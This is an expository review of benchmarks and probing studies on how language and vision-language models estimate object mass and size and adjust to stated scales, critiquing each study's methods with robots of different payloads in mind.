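A probe can supply some of the knowledge it appears to find in a model. Testing it on new objects prevents it from relying on memorised masses. But it could still learn from many labelled vehicles that vehicles weigh a tonne or more, and apply this to any new object whose representation in BERT resembles theirs. BERT would then need to represent only that a van is a vehicle, and the mass would come from the probe's training data. Zhang and colleagues used linear probes partly because earlier work had found them less prone to this problem than more complex ones,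 though a linear probe can still learn what a category usually weighs.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a similar concern on other properties. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had used probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the language model Llama-2, and had taken the probes' success as evidence of a basic model of the world. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. These vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death, compared with 88% to 91% for Llama-2 in the original study.

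The language models did better mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. Vectors built for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places and people that share a name, closed most of the remaining gap and matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death.

Barenholtz's split between groups and members would also be useful for mass, which he did not test. A probe might correctly predict that furniture is heavier than cutlery but not which of two chairs is heavier. Earlier work he cites found that fixed word vectors can recover people's ratings of size, so a probe that predicts rough sizes doesn't show that a model encodes anything beyond such word associations.

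Even if the model contains this information, it may not use it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, which would require changing the internal numbers that carry an object's mass and seeing whether the model's answers change.

More recent probing suggests that reading written numbers is no longer the main obstacle. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) probed Mistral-7B, an open language model, for the magnitude of numerals in its input. On a test that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, a linear probe explained over 99.8% of the variation in the numbers' logarithms. On numerals from scientific papers, it explained 51%. A model that represents "2 kg" perfectly could still be unable to estimate what a bag weighs.

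### Size questions from protons to the universe

Direct questions need no probe, and they test what a model uses when it answers. *POSQA* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2023) contains 12,000 questions comparing the sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is A bigger than B?", and half ask which of the two is bigger or smaller. The sizes come from Nikon's Universcale, a guide to relative size, which lists an atom as 100 picometres across and the Solar System as 9 billion kilometres, about 10²³ times as much. Many pairs differ so much that a very rough idea of each size is enough to answer correctly.

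Models of the time still did badly. Guessing would score 0.50. GPT-3 scored 0.52 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.69 on the other type, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.69 and 0.73. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-3, with 175 billion, on both types. GPT-3 often began with the wrong yes or no and then gave a correct explanation, so at least some of its errors came from the form of the answer rather than a lack of information about the sizes.

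Wording alone changed the scores. Shu and colleagues added sentences that named the two objects but left a blank where each size should have been. Although these sentences contained no information about size, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 on the yes-or-no questions and fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on the "which" questions. A ten-point gap between two models on such a test may therefore have little to do with what they know about size.

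The scoring method may have added errors. For the "which" questions, a program matched each reply to the object whose name was closer to it in spelling. If a model replied with a full sentence mentioning both objects, the program would tend to choose the longer name, whatever the sentence meant.

When the prompt included the true sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.90 on both types of question. When the researchers swapped the two sizes, it scored 0.38 and 0.29. Its scores would have stayed near 0.7 if it had ignored the swapped sizes, and fallen to about 0.10 if it had followed them as closely as the true ones, so it evidently relied mostly on the prompt. Shu and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability to false information. But it is usually better for a robot to use a supplied measurement than the learned prior, because the bag on the table may not be typical.

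On a sample of 100 questions, four human annotators scored 0.88 from memory and 0.86 when they could look things up, while ChatGPT scored 0.77. ChatGPT agreed slightly more with the answers from memory, and the researchers wonder whether it shares biases with human intuition. But the sample is small and the answers from memory were also slightly more accurate, so the difference in agreement is weak evidence of shared biases.

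Most people have no bodily experience of protons or galaxies, so *POSQA* could in principle show whether models know less about things outside the human range. This would require separate scores for pairs of human-sized things and pairs far outside that range, with similar size ratios in both groups. An overall score can't show the difference because it averages over everything from particles to planets.

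### Questions about weight and materials

*PROST* (2021) covers mass, height and circumference, along with properties such as whether people can stack, roll or grasp an object. It concluded that the language models available at the time were inadequate at physical reasoning. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that OPT-175B, a large text-only model, scored 85% on questions about what things are made of but did no better than guessing on mass. Evidently, how well a model knows one physical property doesn't reliably indicate how well it knows another.

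A larger benchmark, *NEWTON* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), covers how materials behave but leaves out weight. Crowd workers rated about 700 household objects as low, moderate or high on eight properties: malleability, elasticity, stiffness, softness, sharpness, brittleness, surface smoothness and surface hardness. The researchers kept only the cases where at least three out of four people agreed on low or high, and generated 160,000 questions from them.

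GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings only 50% of the time when rating single objects on a three-point scale, compared with 84% agreement among the human raters. It got 74% right on questions that named a property and asked, for example, which of two objects has more of it. It did best, at 88%, on everyday scenarios that didn't name the property, such as choosing what to put at the bottom of a backpack. These scenarios offered four objects, only one of which fitted the description, so GPT-4 could often choose correctly without rating any of them correctly.

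Some of the scores for single objects seem to come from models giving the same answer every time. This would explain why three different models scored exactly 61.9% on surface smoothness. Flan-T5-Base, a very small model, scored 79.8% on elasticity compared with GPT-4's 51.3%, but this is not good evidence that it knew more about elastic objects.

The ratings may also be based on what human hands can do. One question asks whether an object can be reshaped, without saying by whom or what. Crowd workers would probably answer "no" for a steel pan, although an industrial press could flatten it. A model that answered "yes" because of the press would be marked wrong. Models that assume a human body by default might therefore score slightly higher on the benchmark, though Wang and colleagues did not test for this default.

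Only one of the nine scenarios involves a robot, which sorts objects by tossing them into bins. GPT-4 had to choose which of four objects to remove first and scored 51%, its lowest result on any scenario. But in the published template, the correct answer is the object with low brittleness and high elasticity, whereas many people would remove the fragile objects and let the robot throw the tough one. Perhaps the designers worried that the tough one would bounce out. The template leaves out how hard the robot throws, which matters at least as much as how brittle the objects are.

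### What newer models use to compare things

These scores are several years old, and models have changed a great deal since. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how ten newer open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, compare items on ten attributes, including building height and river length but not mass. They asked each model for the value of each item separately, then asked which of two items had the higher or lower value, varying the wording and presenting the items in both orders.

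Ranking objects by the models' own numerical estimates gave the right order considerably more often than asking the models to compare the objects directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparisons. Larger models did better, although their numerical estimates weren't always more accurate.

To find out what else influenced the answers, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions in which the larger item was equally often first or second, more or less famous, and more or less associated with words like "longest". The order of the items mattered most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. The chance of a correct answer rose by 10% to 25% when the larger item was also the more famous, and usually by 5% to 15% when it was more associated with such words. For the smallest models, these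 three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did.

Word association would be especially interesting to test for mass. People complain about heavy suitcases because they have to carry them, but they rarely need to mention that a house is heavy. If a model judged weight partly by how often an object appears near "heavy", the things people lift could distort its comparison of two objects even when the question mentions no people. This is only a guess, and the effect Lehmann and colleagues measured was small.

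When the models could reason in writing before answering, all of them relied more on their own numerical estimates, and the gap between large and small models narrowed. A planner that has to compare two masses should therefore probably write down both estimates first.

### Asking for kilograms

A robot has to compare an object's mass with its own payload, so it needs an estimate in kilograms. Yokomizo and colleagues note that existing tests of physical understanding mostly use relative comparisons, even when they involve quantities. They asked VLMs to estimate the masses of everyday objects they had filmed and weighed. They scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5.

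Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 from the video frames alone, which is the score for an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.39. If every estimate were off by exactly that factor, the weakest robot, with its 0.5 kg payload, would be at risk of a wrong decision only for objects between about 0.36 and 0.69 kg. But perfect estimates for half the objects and errors by a factor of 2.3 for the rest could give about the same average.

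Adding the object's measured width and height to the picture also raised the score, to 0.754. Marking the object with a box gave 0.747, and generated pictures of its inside gave 0.738. These modest gains suggest that size was only part of what the model was missing.

*Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (Lian, 2026) separated the ability to rank portions of food from the ability to give their mass in grams. Lian trained DINOv2, a vision model, on 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes and compared it with two VLMs that had no such training, Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna (with reasoning switched off). The table gives the average error in grams.

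| Photographs | Trained DINOv2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | gpt-6-luna | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria dishes | 24.8 | 60.3 | 56.5 | 116.4 |
| Studio portions | 67.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 121.2 |
| Whole foods | 44.7 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 69.2 |
| Meal trays | 467.5 | 248.5 | 225.6 | 373.3 |

The trained model was by far the most accurate on the kind of dish in its training data, but on meal trays it did worse than giving the same answer every time. It could still rank portions of foods it had never seen, though no better than a program that counted food pixels. Bigger portions cover more of the picture, so a model can rank portions correctly without estimating their weight.

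The VLMs performed better on unfamiliar photographs but were still off by about 225 to 250 g on average, and half of the meal trays weighed less than 456 g, close to the weakest robot's payload. Failure to recognise the food doesn't seem to explain the errors, because Qwen's error rose slightly, to 64.4 g, when it was given the true ingredients of the cafeteria dishes. Weight is also unusually hard to judge from photographs of food, since a single picture doesn't show the true scale or what lies under the sauce.

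### Accurate masses and the missing agent

None of these tests of mass and size specifies who will lift the object. Even "The X is heavy" leaves out who would find it heavy. A model can therefore score very well or very badly on them whether or not it has a human-body default.

Two hypothetical models judge the 2 kg bag and the 40 kg crate for the three robots in the earlier example. The first, as before, estimates both masses correctly but applies the human limit of 20 kg to every robot. The second uses each robot's real payload but overestimates every mass by a factor of two, so it puts the bag at 4 kg and the crate at 80 kg.

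| Robot's payload | Correct answer | Exact masses, human limit | Doubled masses, real payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | neither | bag only | neither |
| 3 kg | bag only | bag only | neither |
| 100 kg | both | bag only | both |

The first model would get full marks for estimating mass, but it makes two mistakes in six judgements. The second model would score only 0.5 on the measure that Yokomizo and colleagues used, but it makes one mistake, when it stops the 3 kg robot from lifting the bag. Both models would get every answer right on a test that covered only which object is heavier.

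## Tests that change the stated scale

A model that plans for a small robot arm may be given the arm's payload in its prompt, but this helps only if the model uses that number instead of the one it would otherwise expect. In the *POSQA* experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly answered from the sizes in its prompt, even when the researchers had swapped them. Other tests are harder because they imply an unusual size without stating it or require arithmetic with a stated size.

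### A house inside a light bulb

If someone says that a house is inside a light bulb, a listener can work out that this bulb is bigger than this house, although real bulbs are smaller than houses. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 139 verb phrases that imply a difference in size, such as "contains" and "is covered by", and used a program to combine them with everyday nouns into 1,112 sentences. Some sentences agree with common sense ("He found a key in a key box") and others contradict it ("He found a monitor in a key box"). After each sentence, they asked GPT-3 which of the two objects was bigger "in this situation".

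GPT-3 was right 86% of the time after ordinary sentences and 42% of the time after contradictory ones, while people scored 81% and 80%. With no sentence, GPT-3 picked the object that is usually bigger 76% of the time. If it had ignored the sentences, it would have been right only about 24% of the time after contradictory ones, assuming the pairs were equally hard. So the sentences changed some of its answers, but not most.

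Much of this effect came from the prepositions "in" and "into". The table separates sentences that contain either word from sentences that rely on the verb, such as "A refrigerator fills a bin".

| | Ordinary, "in" or "into" | Ordinary, verb only | Contradictory, "in" or "into" | Contradictory, verb only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94% | 79% | 57% | 30% |
| People | 84% | 80% | 83% | 77% |

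On contradictory sentences without these prepositions, GPT-3 scored 30%, close to what it would have scored by ignoring the sentences. Greater accuracy about ordinary sizes could lower a model's score on contradictory sentences. ALBERT-XXLarge, a smaller model, was right 70% of the time with no sentence but only 35% of the time with a contradictory one. BERT, which did no better than guessing with no sentence, was right about 52% of the time with a contradictory one.

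All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the human result should stay valid longer than the model results. It shows that people readily accept an absurd size when the question makes clear that they should.

### From pixels to metres

A video often doesn't show how big something is, because a toy car filmed close up can look like a real car filmed from further away. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford University and colleagues released *QuantiPhy*, a benchmark with 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. To set the scale, each question gives an object's size, speed or acceleration, and the model has to work out another measurement as a number with a unit.

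In the simpler videos, the camera stays still and the object moves parallel to the image. A single factor, γ, then converts every distance in pixels to a distance in metres:

γ = real length / length in pixels

One video shows a yellow car 135 pixels long, and the prompt gives its length as 5.67 m, so the scale γ is 5.67 / 135 = 0.042 metres per pixel. The car is 58 pixels wide, or about 2.44 m. If it moved 20 pixels in a tenth of a second (an invented figure), its speed would be 200 pixels per second, or 8.4 m/s.

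An acceleration can also set the scale. If a falling ball accelerates at 490 pixels per second squared and the prompt gives gravity as 9.8 m/s², then γ is 9.8 / 490 = 0.02 metres per pixel, and a ball 12 pixels across has a diameter of 24 cm. When an object in a video moves towards or away from the camera, the prompt also includes some distances from the camera.

The researchers tested 21 VLMs and scored each answer by its relative error (the size of the error divided by the true value). An answer earns 10 points out of 100 for each of ten tolerances it meets. The tolerances run from 5% to 90% in the paper's main text, but from 5% to 50% in its supplement and on the *QuantiPhy* project page. If the true speed is 10 m/s, an answer of 12.7 m/s would score 70 with the wider tolerances and 50 with the narrower ones, so it's hard to tell how accurate a model with a score of 50 is.

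The score also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, unlike a logarithmic measure. With the wider tolerances, an answer of half the true value scores 40 and one of double scores 0.

ChatGPT-5.1 had the best overall score of the models, at 53.1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 49.6. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open-weight model, scored 46.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8. People averaged 55.6, but they judged by eye, so higher scores are possible. A program that located objects to the nearest pixel and applied γ could get nearly every simple question right.

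Some of the questions with depth are easier than they look because the prompt already includes the distance being asked for. Three of the examples printed in the paper do this when they ask how far a basketball is from the camera at a certain moment. In one, the prompt gives 1.5640 m and the correct answer is 1.565 m.

The videos range from red blood cells to galaxies, so they could help show whether models do worse outside the human range of sizes. The main scores don't show this because they don't separate the videos by size.

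### Removing the video and altering the measurement

The researchers used 161 of the simpler questions to test what the answers depended on. In one test, they removed only the video from the prompt. In another, they kept the video and multiplied the supplied measurement by ten different factors, from 0.001 to 700. Since every distance depends on γ, a correct answer should change by the same factor as the measurement. A model that used the altered measurement as well as it had used the true one would keep its original score.

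| Model | Original question | No video | Altered measurement | Fall after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 33% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 32% |

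The researchers describe the effect of removing the video as mostly modest, and conclude that many models guess well but measure very little. But ChatGPT-5.1, both Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-32B each lost between 24% and 30% of their score, so they evidently made some use of the video. ChatGPT-5 did much better without the video, which suggests that it had trouble handling video.

A model that scores well without the video may still use the video when it has one. For a car of ordinary proportions, measuring the width and guessing it from the stated length give much the same answer. Given only the yellow car's length, ChatGPT-5.1 made a reasonable estimate of its width but was far off on its speed. Objects with unusual proportions would make a better test, because measuring and guessing would give different answers.

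According to the paper, altering the measurement lowered most models' scores by 80% and the strongest model's by 70%. Its results show smaller drops for most models. The median loss across the 21 models was 51%, only five lost 70% or more, and none lost 80%. ChatGPT-5.1, the strongest model overall, lost 73%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on these 161 questions, lost 51%.

The researchers also write that the answers stayed close to ordinary magnitudes, but this can be true only some of the time. Under the wider tolerances, a model that ignored the altered number and always gave the answer that was correct before the change would average a score of 1. It would score 10 when the factor was 5, because its answer would be 80% too low, and 0 for every other factor.

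All the models in the table scored well above that. If we assume that a model either used the altered number as accurately as the true one or ignored it completely, Qwen3-VL-32B used it about two-thirds of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro about half the time and ChatGPT-5.1 about a quarter of the time. These estimates are rough because a model may instead adjust its answer only partly.

The scoring can barely detect partial adjustment. A model that always moved halfway to the correct answer on a logarithmic scale would average only about 5, even with the wider tolerances. Plotting the logarithm of each answer against the logarithm of the factor would be more informative. The slope would be 1 for a model that adjusted fully to the supplied measurement, 0 for one that didn't adjust, and 0.5 for one that adjusted halfway.

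The researchers also guided the models through the unaltered questions in four steps: measure the known quantity in pixels, work out the scale, measure the unknown quantity in pixels, and convert it. This helped only three of the 21 models. ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 50.1 to 23.1, although ChatGPT-5's rose from 34.2 to 53.7. Many models apparently couldn't do the intermediate measurements reliably, and each mistake carried over into the next step. Lehmann and colleagues found that written reasoning helps models compare two objects, but that may not extend to problems where the model gets the intermediate numbers wrong.

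### Whether a model should believe an absurd measurement

The researchers take the fall in scores as evidence that learned expectations outweigh the information in the prompt. But it may be reasonable for a model to treat an absurd measurement as a mistake. In one example, the researchers multiplied the yellow car's length by 1,000, which made it 5,670 m long. Anyone who read that in an email would assume it was a typo.

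The same is true of the mildest factors. Suppose a model's prior for car length has a typical value of 4.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the natural logarithm. Multiplying 5.67 m by 5 gives about 28 m, which is 9 standard deviations above the typical length. Even if only one prompt in a thousand contained a typing error, one would be far more likely than a 28 m car. Dividing by 5 gives 1.13 m, which is 7 standard deviations below the typical length, though a toy car could be that long.

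The video may also contradict the altered number. Most models scored higher on videos with complex backgrounds than simple ones, and the researchers suggest that tiles, windows and road markings help models judge scale. If so, seeing a car fit in an ordinary lane is good evidence that it isn't several kilometres long.

The procedure left little room for objections. The prompt told the models to give only a number and a unit, and if a reply contained no usable number, the researchers sent the same question again, for up to five attempts in all. The paper is inconsistent about what happened when every attempt failed. Its main text leaves those questions out of the average, while its supplement counts them as zero.

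The example of the 5,670 m car shows how unclear the desired behaviour is. According to the paper, ChatGPT-5.1 identified the length as implausible, ignored both the video and the supplied number, and used a typical ratio of width to length. The *QuantiPhy* project page gives nearly the opposite account: the model does not detect the problem and uses the false length in its calculations, producing extreme errors. The score, however, rewards models for using the false length in this way.

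The paper adds that the model's estimate of the width was about 90% accurate. To get a width from a ratio of width to length, the model needed a length. If the researchers compared the estimate with the altered correct answer, about 2,440 m, that length must have been close to 5,670 m. A typical ratio of 0.4 would then give 2,268 m, which is within 7% of the altered answer. In that case the model ignored the video but followed the supplied number, and the example would count against the claim that learned expectations override it.

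Other tests give models credit for rejecting implausible sizes. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning for VLMs, has a scale consistency category in which models must notice errors such as a mouse that is larger than a chair. To do well on both kinds of test, a model has to tell when a user wants it to accept an odd premise. Kondo and colleagues signalled this with the words "in this situation", whereas the altered prompts in *QuantiPhy* presented the false number in the same way as a true one.

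One of the paper's examples does support the researchers' reading, because the supplied measurement was not absurd. In a simulated scene that looks like a normal indoor court, a basketball accelerates at only about 1 m/s², and the prompt gives its diameter. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the usual acceleration due to gravity, and multiplied it by 1.5 seconds to get a speed of 14.7 m/s. It could have worked out the acceleration and speed from the video and the diameter, but apparently measured nothing. However, this is a single example that the researchers picked by hand after running the model several times and getting very different results.

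The altered-measurement test is less worrying for robots than the paper suggests. A payload of 0.5 kg is normal for a small arm, so a model has no reason to treat it as a mistake. None of the ten factors was between 0.2 and 5, so the test didn't cover believable changes, such as stating that the 5.67 m car is 4 m long. An engineer who typed 3,000 kg instead of 3 kg, perhaps because the datasheet used grams, would want the model to flag such an extreme value.

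The newest model on the project page's leaderboard is ChatGPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the results don't show whether 2026 models follow supplied measurements more closely.

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of physical reasoning in videos, includes some similar tasks. It asks for the size ratio of two objects as a fraction, such as 1/3, and asks how an event would turn out under changed conditions, such as on a cobbled road instead of ice. These changes are believable, so a model can't reasonably dismiss them as errors. Some questions also accept "impossible to determine" as an answer, which *QuantiPhy* did not allow. Peng and colleagues report that current VLMs have substantial limitations in physical reasoning, but their tasks don't alter a supplied measurement.

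### Strong for a novice

A robot's description may also need to change the standard a model uses for words such as "heavy" and "strong" (the threshold t in the earlier account of gradable adjectives). Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, using an imaginary game of tug-of-war. They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model several generations older than ChatGPT-5.1, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

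The prompt described the game as a short computer program in which players' strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The model had to translate a sentence such as "Jack is strong" into a condition of the form "Jack's strength is greater than θ". The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to this condition for θ = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which gave them a distribution over thresholds. People used a slider to mark their own thresholds for the same sentences.

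For "strong", the model assigned most of its probability to thresholds above 50, and for "very strong" the probability shifted higher. For "at least average strength", most of it was at 50. The model's thresholds were significantly similar to people's for every description of strength without a negation.

In a second experiment, the program divided players into beginner, intermediate and professional leagues, with mean strengths of 30, 50 and 70 and the same standard deviation of 20. A player with a strength of 55 would be strong for a beginner but not for a professional, because they would be stronger than about 89% of beginners, 60% of intermediate players and 23% of professionals.

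The model's thresholds were significantly similar to people's for 17 of 18 sentences. The sentences included phrases such as "for a novice" and "for someone new to the game", although the program contained only the word "beginner". The one failure combined an indirect phrase of this kind with "very strong". A stated population could therefore shift the model's standard even when the sentence and the program used different words for it.

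The model did much worse on "weak" and "not strong". Its thresholds for these descriptions were consistently too high, so it would have counted more players as weak than people did. Of these sentences, it was significantly similar to people only on the control, "Jack has at most average strength". If newer models share this problem, it would be safer to give a robot's payload in kilograms than to describe the robot as "not very strong".

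"Significantly similar" is also a lenient standard. It means that the model's distribution was closer to people's than in nearly all random shuffles of the two distributions' values. Two distributions could pass this test and still have different averages. The researchers also used people's answers to the other sentences to adjust the spread of the model's probabilities, so part of the match in shape came from the human data.

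For robots, the main limitation is that a strength of 50 has no meaning outside this game, so the model had no learned prior to override. It would have one for kilograms, because people often write about what is heavy for them. A closer test would describe a group of robot arms with payloads of around 0.5 kg and ask whether a 2 kg bag is heavy for one of them. The model would then have to use the stated payloads even though most people would call the bag light.

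## Comparisons between models and human bodily judgements

A model with a human-body default should match actions to objects much as people do. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, psychologists in Beijing asked people and four language models the same questions about objects and actions. They were mainly interested in how people perceive objects. They asked some of the people, but none of the models, to imagine having a different body.

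### The boundary in people's answers

The study covered 24 objects, including a ball, a piano and an aeroplane, and 14 everyday actions such as grasping, throwing and sitting. The researchers showed 528 people, mostly students at Tsinghua University, nine pictures at a time and asked which objects were, for example, "sit-able". For each object, they calculated the percentage of people who chose it for each action, such as 88% for grasping a hammer. They measured the similarity of two objects as the correlation between their lists of 14 percentages.

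A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. People matched the average object with about a quarter of the actions. Suppose everyone agrees that two objects each suit exactly four of the 14 actions. The correlation is 1 if the objects share all four actions, 0.65 if they share three, 0.30 if they share two and −0.05 if they share one. A correlation near zero therefore means that the objects share about one action.

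The researchers sorted the objects into seven groups by size, averaged the lists within each group, and compared each group with the next one up. The correlation was about zero between the groups averaging 77 cm and 146 cm, but above 0.45 between all other neighbouring groups. People mostly associated the smaller objects with grasping, holding and throwing, and the larger ones with sitting and standing. The step in size between these two groups was no bigger than usual, so it doesn't explain the sudden change in actions.

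Comparing individual objects of similar size put the boundary at about 104 cm. The reported 95% confidence interval, 105 to 130 cm, doesn't include this figure, which suggests that one of the numbers is wrong. The researchers say the boundary matches human body size, but it is well below the 140 to 180 cm they give as the standard range of adult heights.

The boundary also doesn't mark the limit of what one person can lift, so a model could reproduce it perfectly without having learned that limit. In their replies to reviewers, the researchers list "lift" among the three actions most associated with the larger objects, which included a bed and a piano. The questions were in Chinese, so people may have understood the verb to mean several people carrying something together.

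### Imagining the body of a cat or an elephant

The boundary could have fallen near human size by coincidence. To test this, the researchers asked new groups of people to imagine being as small as a cat or as large as an elephant, and reminded them with every question. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how tall they had imagined being and excluded those who gave a height between 100 and 200 cm, which left 100 of the 139 people. The average imagined height was 42 cm in the cat group and 450 cm in the elephant group.

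In the cat group, the boundary moved down by one size group. The correlation there was significantly lower than those on either side (p = 0.039 and 0.047, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05). In the elephant group, the correlations fell among the largest objects, as expected, but the falls weren't significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069), so the researchers describe them only as a trend.

The elephant test was probably too weak to give a clear answer. The standard deviation of the imagined heights was 427 cm, nearly as large as the average, so people may have had very different boundaries that were obscured when their results were combined. Each size group also contained only three or four objects on average.

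Whether the cat group adjusted fully depends on how one measures a cat. A boundary of 104 cm is about 0.62 of the height of a 168 cm adult. The same fraction of the imagined 42 cm height is 26 cm, which is too low because the boundary fell between two groups of objects that were all at least about 30 cm across. But the researchers measured objects along the diagonal, and a typical cat measured this way is 77 cm. The same fraction of that length would put the boundary at 48 cm, which fits the result.

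### The same questions for language models

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the task through ChatGPT, using the objects' names instead of pictures. They held 20 separate conversations with each model and treated the percentage in which it chose an object as equivalent to the percentage of people who chose it. They also ran two older models, BERT and GPT-2, 20 times each with some random variation, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each object's name as the missing word in a sentence about "sit-able" things.

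The researchers measured the dip in similarity by how far the correlation between the 77 cm and 146 cm groups fell below the correlations on either side. They then randomly shuffled the data 5,000 times to estimate how often a dip that deep would occur by chance. The table gives the p-values for the whole dip and for each side of it.

| Who answered | Whole dip | Compared with smaller objects | Compared with larger objects |
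|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.015 | below 0.001 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4 | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.17 |
| BERT and GPT-2 | above 0.46 | – | – |

GPT-4 had a significant but shallower dip in the same place as people (p = 0.046). GPT-3.5 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), but this difference is far too small to show that GPT-4 was more human-like. Both models clearly associated different actions with objects just below and just above the boundary. The evidence is weaker on the upper side of the dip, so it is less clear that the models treated the larger objects as a group with actions of its own, as people did.

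BERT and GPT-2 showed no significant dip, and the researchers suggest that the boundary appears only once a model is good enough at language. But these two models were tested with fill-in-the-blank sentences instead of direct questions. The probability of a word in a blank depends partly on how common the word is, so this test may have missed a boundary that direct questions would have shown.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how big its body would be if it had one. It gave the size of an average adult, about 167.6 cm tall, and explained that this would let it interact with the world and people in a familiar way. The researchers write that this height corresponds to the location of the models' boundary, but 167.6 cm is above even the 146 cm group. The answer is also weak evidence about which body GPT-4 assumes when it judges objects, since a model could choose a human body when asked and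 still judge correctly for a robot.

### A human answer to a question about people

The researchers asked the ChatGPT models only which objects were "sit-able", "grasp-able" and so on. They did not assign any model in the study a different body, such as a cat's or an elephant's. In ordinary English, "sit-able" means that a person can sit on the object, so the human answer was also the correct one. The experiment shows that GPT-4 had a human-like boundary when no body was specified, but it can't show whether that boundary would change if the prompt specified a different body.

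A researcher could easily run the missing test by telling a model that it controls a robot 42 cm tall and asking the same questions about all 14 actions. If the boundary stayed near a metre, this would be good evidence that the model defaults to a human body even when the prompt describes another one. If the boundary moved, the human body would be only the model's starting assumption. People's answers in the cat condition would be a useful comparison, because people have no experience of being 42 cm tall with adult knowledge either.

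No one appears to have published this test, or a repeat of the original one on newer models. The ChatGPT models date from 2023 and are several generations old. The researchers suggest that if a model has learned a sense of body size from human writing, it may need to be adjusted for robots that are not human-sized.

### What the reviewers disputed

In the reviews published alongside *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, editors at the journal eLife called the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete", a rating that means the main claims are only partially supported.

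One reviewer pointed out that text about actions mostly describes typical human behaviour, so the models' boundary may reflect the statistics of that text and provide no independent evidence about how objects and bodies are related. The researchers largely agreed. They replied that they had wanted to know whether such a boundary could arise from language alone, and they added a warning that the models may not represent affordances as people do. The objection matters for a theory of human perception, but it is much less of a problem for the idea of a human-body default, which is supposed to come from human writing.

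Another reviewer thought 24 objects and 14 actions were too few to support general conclusions, and noted that size is likely to vary with other properties. The researchers replied that the objects came from an established study of object size and the actions from a large collection of videos of human activity. They accepted that they could locate the boundary more precisely with a bigger set.

This objection is more serious for the models than for the people. Many objects a little over a metre across are furniture, and many smaller ones are tools or containers. A model might separate beds from hammers because people write about them in different contexts, without relating either to the size of a body. The cat condition helps to rule this out for people, because the boundary moved while the objects stayed the same, but there was no such condition for the models.

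The same reviewer rejected the claim that the imagination experiment shows a causal link between body size and affordances, because different people took part in each condition. The researchers replied that imagining one body could affect how someone imagines the next, and that they had assigned people at random. Random assignment makes the cat and elephant groups comparable, but the people who answered for their own bodies had taken part in an earlier experiment, so the comparison between a cat's body and a human one wasn't randomised. The researchers also excluded people based on their imagined heights, but report that a narrower exclusion range of 140 to 180 cm gave the same results.

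A reviewer of *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* asked in the first round of review how else the study could have turned out, since nobody would say that aeroplanes are graspable. The researchers replied that the open question was whether actions would change gradually with size or abruptly at some point. That is a fair defence of the experiment on people, but a dip in a model's results shows only that the model has learned a very familiar difference between small and large things.

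The paper also includes a brain-scanning experiment with 12 people. In two brain regions, responses to a bottle and a football depended on whether an action suited the object, but responses to a bed and a piano did not. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the brain treats only objects within the body's size range as things to act on. The reviewers thought the sample was too small for more than a pilot study, and one added that the conclusion seemed to conflict with the earlier finding that people associate sitting and standing with large objects.

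### Seeing from the height of a person

A robot's body also determines where its camera is. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well VLMs follow what a household robot is doing from pictures taken by its own camera. The robot carries out tasks in a simulated home, such as putting a tomato in the fridge. In one version, the model is given the first picture and the actions in the right order, and has to put the remaining pictures in order. In the other, it is given the pictures in order and has to arrange the actions.

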